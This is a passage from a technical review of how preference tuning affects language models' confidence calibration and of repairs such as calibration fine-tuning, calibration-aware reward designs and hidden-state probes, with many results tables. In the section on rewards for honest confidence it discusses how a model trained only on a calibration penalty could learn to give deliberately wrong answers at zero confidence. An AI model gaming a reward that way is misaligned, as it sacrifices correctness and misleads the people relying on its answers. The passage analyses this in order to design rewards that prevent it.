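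| Stated chance | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The stated chances of success were poorly calibrated (ECE 0.513), but they tended to be higher for the conjectures that were solved (AUROC 0.714). Someone who tried only the 17 conjectures with a stated chance of at least 75% would have found four of the nine solutions. With so few successes, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.10. The true uncertainty is larger because some of the solved problems were closely related.

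Part of the overconfidence comes from how Khaitan and colleagues built the list. If a model's estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, choosing only the problems with high estimates favours the ones it has overestimated. This selection effect can hardly explain the whole gap between 62% and 10%.

### A reading of an internal signal, or an imitation?

Xiong and colleagues suggested that models may imitate how people talk about certainty, since people also prefer high, round numbers. If so, the confidence a model states might have little to do with anything it computes about its answer.

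In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for such a computation, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a trivia question, its own answer, a line break, and then a request to rate its confidence. A language model's internal state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so any confidence information at the line break must have been computed before the model was asked for a rating.

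The researchers took the line-break state from a question where the model had stated low confidence and put it into one where it had stated high confidence. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence did not produce these shifts, so the state carries information about confidence and not only about the particular answer.

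They also blocked the flow of information from earlier tokens to the point where the model produces its rating. Blocking the question and the answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token. Blocking the line break changed up to 21%. The model was therefore not working out its confidence from scratch when asked. Most ratings still did not change, so the line break can't be the only route for this information. The main pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

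The signal contains information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the line-break state explained 38%. Despite this extra information, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the average log probability of the answer's tokens did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). Either stated confidence partly reflects things unrelated to correctness, or the model loses useful information when it turns the signal into words.

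Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, present evidence for imitation. For each question, they retrieved ten training examples that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence score. They then estimated which examples had more influence on the score the model gave, by comparing how each text would change the model in training.

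In OLMo2-13B, examples about the topic outweighed examples of confidence talk 0.78 times for every time the reverse was true, compared with 1.42 times in OLMo2-7B. The larger model thus seemed to rely more on generic talk about confidence, and the smaller one more on relevant content.

This is weaker evidence than the experiments on Gemma, because Xia and colleagues estimated influence without changing the training data or the model's internal states. When they left the stated confidence out of the calculation, the ratios were almost the same, at 0.75 and 1.41. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the method measures something other than the source of the stated confidence.

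Both explanations could be partly right. An internal signal may determine which answers get higher numbers, while habits learned from human text and from tuning determine how high the numbers are. This would explain why ChatGPT's estimates for the conjectures ranked them fairly well but were about six times too high on average. Better prompts would then help only to a limited extent, because the model has to learn what its numbers should mean from questions with checked answers.

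## Can further training restore calibration, and at what cost?

Training on questions with checked answers can cut a tuned model's calibration error to a few percentage points on similar questions. One method does this by correcting the answer probabilities. Most of the others teach the model to give a separate confidence estimate with its answer, without correcting those probabilities. The drawbacks include the need for labelled data, longer replies and sometimes lower accuracy. Much of the calibration error can also return on new kinds of question.

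### Fine-tuning on exam questions

Xiao and colleagues, who linked overconfidence to preference collapse, proposed calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) in the same 2025 paper. Despite the name, the basic version has no term for calibration. It is ordinary SFT on multiple-choice questions, with the loss

−ln π(y|x)

where x is the question with its options and y is the letter of the right answer. Like the SFT in *Know When You're Wrong*, it trains the model on the kind of question used in the test. Xiao and colleagues found that CFT greatly reduced confidence in wrong answers and slightly raised it in right ones.

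A second version, regularized CFT (RCFT), aims for higher accuracy. Its loss also includes the log loss on the words of the question itself, so that the model learns more about the subject. On its own, this loss gave high accuracy but poor calibration, so the researchers added a penalty: the squared difference between the model's option probabilities and a set of calibrated target probabilities. Nobody knows the true targets, so RCFT estimates them with an expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the targets and training on them:

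1. Sort the training questions into bins by the model's confidence in its chosen option.
2. Measure the accuracy in each bin, and use it as the target for the chosen options there. Divide the rest of the probability among the other options, based on the model's current probabilities.
3. Train the model on the combined loss, then sort the questions again.

These steps amount to ordinary recalibration, except that training builds the correction into the weights. The penalty can't work alone, and a model trained on it without the rest of the loss ended up guessing at random, with an ECE near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

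Four tuned models were trained further on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA, then tested on 2,000 others from the same sources. Each cell of the table gives the ordinary ECE followed by the classwise ECE, which averages the gap over all the option letters, not just the chosen one.

| Model | Before | Temperature | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 / 0.095 | 0.113 / 0.034 | 0.024 / 0.058 | 0.090 / 0.077 |
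| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 / 0.098 | 0.060 / 0.049 | 0.038 / 0.058 | 0.047 / 0.046 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 / 0.087 | 0.067 / 0.036 | 0.054 / 0.080 | 0.099 / 0.081 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 / 0.091 | 0.080 / 0.040 | 0.065 / 0.071 | 0.098 / 0.088 |

For all four models, CFT gave the lowest ordinary ECE, but scaling with a single temperature gave a lower classwise ECE than CFT. The two measures can rank methods differently because some errors cancel in the ordinary ECE, such as when a model is overconfident when it chooses A and underconfident when it chooses D.

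Even CFT's lead on the ordinary ECE may be partly due to a weak comparison. The matched temperatures that Jin and colleagues fitted to the same four models worked about as well as CFT, although the questions were not the same. It is therefore unclear whether CFT calibrates a model any better than a single well-fitted temperature does on multiple-choice questions like those in the training set.

CFT also raised accuracy by one to four percentage points, which temperature scaling cannot do. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in training, CFT reduced ECE from 0.133 to 0.023 for Olmo2 and from 0.132 to 0.042 for Mistral, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.116 and 0.099. For Tülu 3 and Vicuna, temperature scaling did slightly better. ARC-Challenge is also a multiple-choice test, so these results don't show that the correction carries over to free-form answers.

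The models kept the benefits of preference tuning. When GPT-4 compared their replies with those of the original models, the CFT versions won between 46% and 62% of the time. On the paired responses in UltraFeedback, all four models gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one slightly more often than before. Of the methods in this section, only CFT clearly restores calibrated answer probabilities, though some of the information needed to do this may have come from its labelled questions.

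### Does high accuracy rule out calibration?

RCFT raised Tülu 3's accuracy on the mixed test from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090, compared with 0.024 with CFT. Xiao and colleagues explain this with a theory of two regimes. Their target is the most accurate of all models with an ECE of zero, and its accuracy is the threshold between the regimes. A model below the threshold, in the "calibratable" regime, can reach an ECE of zero without losing accuracy, but a model above it must lose accuracy to do so.

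The paper also proves that, for every level of accuracy, some model has a classwise ECE of at most twice the distance between that accuracy and the threshold. If the threshold is 60%, for example, some model with 50% accuracy has a classwise ECE of at most 0.20. Nobody knows where the threshold lies for a real model, and the paper leaves this as an open problem.

Such a threshold may not limit real models. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95. Changing each 0.95 to 0.80 reduces the ordinary ECE to zero without changing any answers, so the model becomes calibrated and stays 80% accurate. The same relabeling would work for any more accurate model. The experiments do show a trade-off, but it probably reflects how far this kind of training moves a model rather than a limit on how accurate a calibrated model can be.

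RCFT's accuracy gain also transferred poorly. Tülu 3 improved by 21 points on the mixed test but by only 2 on ARC-Challenge. Three thousand questions seem too few to teach a model that much medicine, law and history, so part of the gain may come from similar questions appearing in both the training and test sets.

### Training a model to report its confidence

Another approach is to train the model to state how likely its answer is to be right, rather than to adjust its answer probabilities. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. If GPT-3 got 60% of a certain type of sum right, the training target for sums of that type was "60%". The experiment showed that a model can learn to state calibrated confidence, but because GPT-3 was a base model, it did not test whether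 training can restore calibration lost in RLHF.

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) instead used individual graded answers to train models to predict whether an answer was right. They found that about a thousand graded examples were enough to beat methods that need no training. Adjusting the model's own weights with LoRA worked better than training a small classifier on its unchanged hidden states.

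Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to answer a question and to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether they know the answer. The model gets the two questions in separate conversations, so it can't simply check an answer it has already written. It earns one point for a correct answer and another if its "yes" or "no" matches whether that answer was correct.

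| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

If the model has a probability p of answering correctly, "yes" earns 2p points on average and "no" always earns 1, so the model does best to say "yes" when p is above 0.5. This scoring teaches the model to judge whether p is above 50% but gives it no reason to distinguish 60% from 95%. Without the point for correctness, a model could get a perfect score by answering every question wrong and saying "no" each time.

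The researchers trained the models with an evolution strategy instead of the usual gradients. They added random noise to the weights to create many slightly different copies, scored each copy on both questions, and shifted the weights towards the noise that gave above-average scores.

Before the further training, the tuned Qwen2.5 3B said that it knew 23% of the TriviaQA answers it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After it, the figures were 71% and 31%. These percentages follow from the accuracy and error rates that Park and colleagues report. They summarize the difference as d′, which is 0 when a model is as likely to say it knows the answers it gets wrong as the ones it gets right. d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above the 0.94 of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the 0.95 of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though both of those models knew far more of the answers.

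Accuracy also rose, from 36% to 51%. Training can hardly have taught a small model so many new facts, so it probably also improved how the model handled the prompt. In the other four open models, d′ rose to about 0.9, and accuracy fell in only one, by one point.

All of these methods add a new source of confidence alongside the answer probabilities. The probability of "yes" can serve as a confidence score, but it doesn't help someone who reads the probability of the answer itself.

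### Reward models that favour confident wording

Developers could instead change the training that causes the problem. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) first tested whether reward models encourage models to state high confidence. They used RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected response, and added a random high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence score to the end of each response.

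When two copies of a response differed only in their confidence scores, ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3, gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward in 97% of cases for preferred responses and 87% for rejected ones. It ranked the rejected response above the preferred one in 8% of pairs without confidence scores, but in 59% when the rejected response had high confidence and the preferred one had low confidence. A model tuned with DPO, which can also serve as a reward model, had a weaker bias, giving a higher reward to the high-confidence copy about 60% of the time.

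Leng and colleagues proposed two changes to PPO, neither of which needs questions with known answers. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on copies of each response with high and low confidence. For a preferred response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the loss is

−ln σ(R(y_c, high) − R(y_c, low)) − ln σ(R(y_r, low) − R(y_r, high))

R is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. The loss falls as the reward model assigns higher rewards to high confidence on preferred responses and to low confidence on rejected ones. PPO then runs as usual, with a request for a confidence score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts.

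The retraining only partly worked. Before it, a Llama 3 reward model scored the high-confidence copy of a rejected response higher 94% of the time, and afterwards it did so 38% of the time. An unbiased judge's rate would have been closer to zero.

PPO-C, the second method, leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the confidence score s from the reply, obtains the reward r for what remains, and compares this with a running average r̄ of recent rewards. The final reward is

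r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where s runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1. A reply with a reward of 2 ends up with 2.8 if the model stated a confidence of 0.9, and 1.2 if it stated 0.1. A reply with a reward of 0 ends up with −0.8 and 0.8, respectively.

The researchers tested both methods on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using six sets of questions about mathematics, science, common sense, misconceptions, counting and professional knowledge. Each cell of the table shows ECE, AUROC and accuracy, averaged over the six sets, when the models reasoned step by step.

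| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.348 / 0.570 / 58% | 0.342 / 0.570 / 62% |
| PPO | 0.298 / 0.579 / 64% | 0.337 / 0.557 / 63% |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 0.348 / 0.538 / 64% | 0.333 / 0.554 / 64% |
| PPO-M | 0.256 / 0.573 / 66% | 0.272 / 0.602 / 63% |
| PPO-C | 0.208 / 0.575 / 66% | 0.296 / 0.596 / 64% |

In Leng and colleagues' detailed results, ordinary PPO raised ECE in only 11 of 24 comparisons with SFT alone, counting the tests with and without step-by-step reasoning. This doesn't support their statement that PPO made calibration worse. One reason is that PPO made the models more accurate, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when confidence is already high. The third row, where PPO included requests for confidence but kept the biased reward model, is better evidence of harm from the reward model. Llama's ECE rose by 0.05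 and its AUROC fell towards chance, though Mistral hardly changed.

Of the two new methods, PPO-C had lower ECE than ordinary PPO in all 24 comparisons, and PPO-M had lower ECE in 23. Scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, two tests of general helpfulness, were about the same as with ordinary PPO. But AUROC remained low, and for Llama it did not improve, so most of the gain came from lower confidence overall rather than from better recognition of errors.

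The form of the reward may be part of the problem. PPO-C's reward is linear in the stated confidence s, so a model does best to state 1 when it expects an above-average reward and 0 otherwise, never an intermediate value such as 0.7. PPO-M has a similar weakness, because its reward model learns only whether high confidence is better than low, not what a confidence of 6 should mean. Both methods also judge confidence against human preference, which is only a rough guide to correctness.

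The paper's CDPO method extends PPO-M's loss to models that have already been through DPO. On a Mistral model, CDPO reduced the average ECE over the same six tests with reasoning from 0.329 to 0.184 and raised the average AUROC from 0.564 to 0.657. More than half of the drop in ECE came from the extra training data, since ordinary DPO on the same preference pairs reduced it to 0.241.

These methods change the confidence a model states. Nothing in PPO-M, PPO-C or CDPO rewards a model for calibrated answer probabilities.

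### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, designed a reward for which an honest number is always the best one to state. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, gives an answer, assesses how certain it is, and then states a confidence q. Its reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards correctness, as in RLVR. The second is the Brier score for that one answer, with a minus sign.

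Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Subtracting this from the expected value of c, which is p, gives the average reward:

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q equals p and grows with the difference between them, so stating the true probability maximizes the average reward. If p is 0.7, a stated confidence of 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, compared with 0.43 for 0.95 and 0.45 for 0.5. The first term, p², rises with p, so among replies that state their true probability, the one most likely to be right has the highest average reward.

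Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest answer with a 70% chance of being right would earn −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. Damani and colleagues warn that models trained only for calibration could learn to give such wrong answers. Adding the correctness term raises the honest answer's average reward to 0.49, while the deliberately wrong answer still earns 0.

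Some proper scoring rules can still make deliberate errors pay off. If log loss replaces the Brier penalty, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is again worse than a deliberate error, since an error given with zero confidence earns 0. The same is true whenever the chance of being right, p, is below about 0.65. Giving correctness more weight lowers this threshold but never eliminates it, because log loss has no upper bound near p = 0. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so a correctness weight of 1 is enough.

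The proof assumes that the model can estimate p for each question. If it can't tell hard questions from easy ones, the best it can do is state its average accuracy every time. A proper score rewards a model for using the information it has about its own errors, but cannot create that information by itself.

### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, in which each question comes with several paragraphs and the answer requires combining two of them. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They tested the model on HotpotQA and six other sets of trivia, science, mathematics and common-sense questions.

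| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | Six other tests: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 54% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| RLVR and a separate classifier | 63% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 54% / 0.24 / 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56% / 0.21 / 0.68 |

The classifier in the third row is a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, trained on graded answers much as in Kapoor and colleagues' work. RLCR did slightly better than the classifier on HotpotQA and was clearly better at separating right from wrong answers on the other tests, and it needs only one model. The figures in the other rows are for stated confidence, which a base model hasn't been trained to express as a number, so they don't contradict the good calibration of base models' answer probabilities.

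On new tests, RLCR removed about half of the error in the base model's stated confidence, but the remaining ECE of 0.21 is large. The trained model also sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

Most of the benefit comes from the reward rather than from asking the model to assess its uncertainty. Prompting the RLVR model to do this reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 even when prompted to skip the assessment. The RLCR model's replies averaged 249 tokens with the assessment and 113 without it, compared with 92 for RLVR.

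The paper also reports results for another measure of confidence, the average probability that the RLVR model gave to the tokens of its answer. On HotpotQA, this measure had an ECE of 0.36 and an AUROC of 0.72, the latter slightly higher than RLCR's. The probabilities were too high but tended to be higher for correct answers, so rescaling them could have removed much of the calibration error on that test. On mathematics problems, after training on mathematics, the measure's AUROC was 0.52, so rescaling would not have helped identify wrong answers. RLCR's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67 on those problems.

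RLCR does not restore the answer probabilities. Its reward is highest when the model always gives the answer most likely to be right, so it encourages the same sharpening as RLVR, though it also trains the model to state a calibrated confidence. Damani and colleagues started from a base model and used RLCR in place of the usual training, so they did not test whether it can repair a model that has already been through that training.

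### When calibration and accuracy compete

In theory, RLCR's calibration term does not reduce accuracy. In Damani and colleagues' main experiments, accuracy was within a point of RLVR's on both HotpotQA and mathematics. A variant with a short round of SFT before RLCR had the best calibration on mathematics, but its accuracy on unrelated tests was 44%, compared with the base model's 48%. The researchers suspect that the SFT made the model forget some of its other skills.

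Later work found a trade-off in RLCR itself. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used RLCR to train two Qwen3 base models on competition mathematics. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME, a hard high-school contest, peaked at around step 400 and then fell, while its Brier score continued to improve. The 1.7-billion-parameter model evidently ended up using only three confidence values (0, 0.1 and 0.2). Arora and colleagues used RLCR as the baseline for their own method, so they had less reason to tune it well.

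The reward formula suggests one explanation for both results. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q², a difference of 2q. That difference is 1.8 points at a confidence of 0.9, 0.2 at 0.1, and 0 at 0. A model that fails at most problems learns to state low confidence, and then has little incentive to improve on them. This would matter most for small models and on hard problems such as those in AIME.

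*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in methods that train accuracy and calibration together, and attributes this to conflicting gradients, meaning that an update that improves one can harm the other. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best possible policy and not the updates made during training. The paper proposes training the two separately, using the model's accuracy over a group of attempts as the target for its confidence. This target is much less noisy than a single right or wrong answer. If 20 of 32 attempts at a problem succeed, for example, the target is 0.63.

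*Scaling with Confidence* (2026) addresses the risk that models will learn to be "calibrated but wrong". Its reward has three terms. The first rewards correct answers. The second adds a bonus if the model states confidence above 5 out of 10 on a right answer, or 5 or below on a wrong one, and a penalty otherwise. The third depends on how often the model solved the question before training. The second term has the same limitation as the yes-or-no reward of Park and colleagues, because it is the same for a confidence of 6 as for a 10.

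Arora and colleagues' own method does without a confidence number. The model may abstain, and a setting c between 0 and 1 determines how much abstaining is worth compared with a right answer. Simply paying c points for abstaining often failed, because the model learned to abstain every time and then had almost no successes to learn from. Their solution was to maximize

(1 − c) ln P(right) + c ln(1 − P(wrong))

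The first term falls without limit as right answers become rare, which keeps pushing the model to attempt the problems. On AIME, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of attempts, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. This may be more useful than a calibrated number to someone who only needs to know whether to rely on an answer.

RLCR may be even harder to apply to a model that has already been tuned. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tests a similar reward on the tuned Qwen3-14B with TriviaQA questions. Over 437 training steps, the model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy varied from 69% to 81% across different stretches of training. The paper describes these runs as lightly tuned, so the failure may not be general.

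*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a likely cause. GRPO can reinforce only the confidence values that appear in the model's own sampled responses. If all 32 responses to a question give a confidence of about 0.92, the model can't learn from them that 0.6 would have received a higher reward. A base model whose stated confidence varies more would give GRPO a wider range of values to reinforce.

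Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because it trains the model directly on the confidence levels it should state. After failing with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, the researchers trained a probe to estimate correctness from the model's hidden states, then fine-tuned the model to state those estimates. This lowered the ECE to 0.031 on questions like those in training.

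## Does the uncertainty information survive tuning?

For short factual questions, most of the uncertainty information probably survives tuning. In the few direct comparisons, tuned models separate their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as base models do, and their hidden states often separate the two better than their output probabilities do. The clearest failures are high-confidence errors, and base models make some of these too.

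### What a successful repair proves

A repair can work even if the tuned model has kept no information about its uncertainty, because the repair may supply that information itself.

Temperature scaling applies the same number to every question, so it can't add information about which questions are doubtful. If confidence still varies after rescaling and matches accuracy at each level, the tuned model's outputs must already have separated safer answers from riskier ones. The reliability diagrams behind the T = 2.5 result of Kadavath and colleagues provide this kind of evidence. A low ECE alone is much weaker evidence, since the second model in the two-model example reached an ECE of zero by giving every answer a confidence of 0.70. The same reasoning applies to DACA, which takes its target from a base model but still changes only one number.

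Researchers can sample several answers from a tuned model or ask it how sure it is. Neither method uses outside information, so any errors they reveal were detectable from the tuned model alone.

Scoring each reply with the base model, by contrast, would work just as well if tuning had erased all uncertainty information from the tuned model. Its success therefore shows only that the base model can be used to judge the answers.

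Training on labelled answers, as in CFT, may teach a model something it had lost or never had. Kapoor and colleagues found that capable models readily learn to predict whether another model's answers are right, without access to that model's internals. So a model that is well calibrated after such training may have learned to recognise hard questions and implausible answers, even if its own uncertainty information did not survive tuning.

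Their results also show that calibration can improve substantially while discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, barely changes. Adding a penalty that kept the trained model's predictions close to the original's reduced average ECE from 0.299 to 0.108, but raised AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716.

Other kinds of training may improve discrimination more. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* measures the error rate among a model's most confident answers, averaged over every possible share of answers accepted. For Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, this average was 0.60 before training, 0.56 after RLVR and 0.44 with the paper's own method. Some of the gain may come from better answers, since the measure also depends on accuracy.

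### The linear map from tuned to base

BaseCal-Proj is the hardest repair to interpret. It uses no labels, and once trained, its only input is the tuned model's hidden states. Tan and colleagues conclude from its success that tuning does not entirely erase calibration information. But some of that information may come from the map that BaseCal-Proj applies to the hidden states, because the map is fitted to the base model. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose hidden states contain 4,096 numbers each, the map has about 17 million fitted numbers (4,096 × 4,096 weights plus 4,096 constants).

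Memorization is unlikely to explain the map's success. Each of its 4,096 outputs depends on 4,097 fitted numbers, fewer than the 10,000 training questions that most of the datasets supplied. The map for Llama also worked on datasets not used to fit it. It is less clear whether the map recovers uncertainty information that the tuned model kept from its base, or estimates from the text how uncertain a base model would be.

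Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, show that one model's hidden states can be used to predict another's confidence. They trained a linear classifier on the hidden states of LLaMA 7B to predict how certain LLaMA 65B would be about the next token. They used only tokens on which the small model was uncertain, with an entropy between 2 and 3 bits. The classifier separated tokens on which the large model was almost certain from those on which it was as uncertain as the small one, with an AUROC of 0.93. A threshold on the small model's entropy had an AUROC of only 0.54.

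The small LLaMA was never a version of the large one, so its states can't contain the large model's uncertainty as a leftover from earlier training. But the two models learned from the same data, which probably helped the classifier. The researchers also made the task easier by leaving out intermediate cases. With those included, the classifier's accuracy fell from 85% to about 75%.

A control experiment could settle what BaseCal-Proj shows. Researchers would run an unrelated model of similar size and ability on the same questions and replies, then fit the same kind of map from its hidden states to those of Llama's base model. If the two models split text into different tokens, the researchers would have to match states at points where a token ends in both.

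If the unrelated model's map worked as well as the map from the tuned model's own states, we would learn little from BaseCal-Proj about what tuning preserves. If the tuned model's map did clearly better, its states would contain something specific to the old uncertainty. The comparison should include AUROC, because both maps could reduce ECE just by lowering confidence. Tan and colleagues report neither the control nor AUROC.

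However, their Brier scores give some indirect evidence. When two methods have similarly low ECE on the same answers, most of any difference in Brier score comes from how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The table gives ECE and then Brier score for two tuned models. The temperature comes from labelled answers for TriviaQA and from DACA for MMLU, where the temperature from labelled answers failed for Olmo2.

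| Model and test | One temperature | Linear map | Base model scores the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.023 / 0.170 | 0.039 / 0.185 | 0.031 / 0.172 |
| Olmo2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.029 / 0.194 | 0.031 / 0.197 | 0.027 / 0.195 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.047 / 0.180 | 0.034 / 0.150 | 0.038 / 0.147 |
| Olmo2-7B, MMLU | 0.056 / 0.190 | 0.053 / 0.177 | 0.047 / 0.172 |

On TriviaQA, the tuned models' rescaled probabilities were as informative as the base models' scores, so tuning apparently removed no uncertainty information that the base models could restore.

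On MMLU, the base models separated right answers from wrong ones better than the tuned models did, and the linear map recovered most of the difference. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the map's Brier score was 0.166, compared with 0.162 for DACA's temperature and 0.147 for the base model. The Llama and Olmo2 results suggest that the hidden states contain useful information missing from the output probabilities, but without the control we can't say that this information is left over from the base model's uncertainty.

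### Discrimination before and after tuning

Tuning ideally shifts the log odds between two answers by their reward gap divided by β, which could help or harm discrimination. If the gap is larger when the preferred answer is right, the tuned model's confidence becomes more informative. If the gap depends on something unrelated to correctness, such as style, it adds noise to that confidence.

Suppose the standard deviation of this noise across questions is three times that of the reference model's log odds. The correlation between the old and new log odds is then 1/√(1 + 3²), or about 0.32, so the old information is still there but mostly hidden by the noise.

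In an early comparison from 2023, *Just Ask for Calibration* examined the answer probabilities of Llama-2-70B before and after RLHF, and found that both ECE and selective accuracy generally got worse. The drop in selective accuracy does not show that the model became worse at ranking its answers, because this measure (the paper's "AUC") also falls if the tuned model gets more questions wrong.

AUROC avoids this problem, though few researchers report it for a base model and its tuned version on the same questions. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) reports both for Llama 2, using three measures of uncertainty. These are semantic entropy, predictive entropy (the average negative log probability of several sampled replies, without grouping them by meaning) and the negative log probability of a single reply.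 The table shows AUROC for the base model, then for the RLHF version.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Predictive entropy | Single reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.80 |
| SciQA (scholarly knowledge) | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.50 / 0.66 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.89 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.75 | 0.61 / 0.70 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no reasoning) | 0.52 / 0.63 | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.54 / 0.61 |
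| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 0.46 / 0.43 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.60 |

RLHF made the 70-billion-parameter model more confident and its responses less varied, but semantic entropy distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones about as well on average, with an AUROC of 0.68 before RLHF and 0.69 after. AUROC fell on CoQA and rose on TriviaQA and StrategyQA. On GSM8K, semantic entropy did not help find errors before or after RLHF.

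The large improvement for single replies may come mostly from format. A reply's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so a long reply looks more uncertain than a short one. If the base model's replies varied more in length, this would have added noise to its scores.

The uncertainty information that remains after RLHF is useful in practice. When Tomani and colleagues discarded the 25% of the RLHF model's TriviaQA answers with the highest semantic entropy, accuracy rose from 84.4% to 92.6%.

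These comparisons are unavoidably weakened because the base and tuned models give different answers, so each AUROC is measured on a different set of errors. If tuning corrected the errors that were easiest to detect, AUROC could fall even though the model had lost no information. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and heavier tuning might have a different effect.

Tuning may also move uncertainty information from the probabilities into the wording. Tomani and colleagues counted hedge words such as "perhaps" to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, such as what colour of iPhone Einstein preferred. RLHF raised the AUROC of this count from 0.69 to 0.75, while the AUROC of predictive entropy fell from 0.64 to 0.59. On ordinary questions, however, the count barely predicted whether the RLHF model's answers were right (average AUROC 0.53).

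### Reading correctness from hidden states

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested whether the hidden states of two base models and their tuned versions contain information about errors in the models' answers. The models answered in their own words, and the researchers located the answer itself within each response, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They trained a logistic regression on the hidden state at the answer's last token to predict whether the answer was right. They used ten datasets, ranging from trivia and arithmetic to film reviews.

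The table compares this classifier with one of the better output measures, the lowest probability of any token in the answer. All figures are AUROC.

| Model | TriviaQA: output | TriviaQA: classifier | Ten datasets: output | Ten datasets: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
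| Llama-3-8B, tuned | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

Mistral's results on TriviaQA are what we would expect if tuning had hidden the uncertainty information without destroying it. In the base model, the output probabilities were as informative as the classifier. After tuning, the probabilities were much less informative, but the classifier worked as well as before.

The pattern is weaker in Llama, and results on the other datasets are mixed. For example, tuning raised the AUROC of Llama's output from 0.78 to 0.86 on arithmetic but lowered it from 0.88 to 0.74 on film reviews. Orgad and colleagues prompted the base and tuned models differently, which may explain some of these changes. They designed the experiment to study errors in general, not to measure the effect of tuning.

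The classifier was trained on labelled answers, up to 10,000 per dataset, so it may partly have learned what hard questions look like. On TriviaQA, a classifier applied at the end of the question, before the tuned Mistral had written any of its answer, already had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.85 at the answer itself. Much of the signal therefore does not depend on which answer the model gives.

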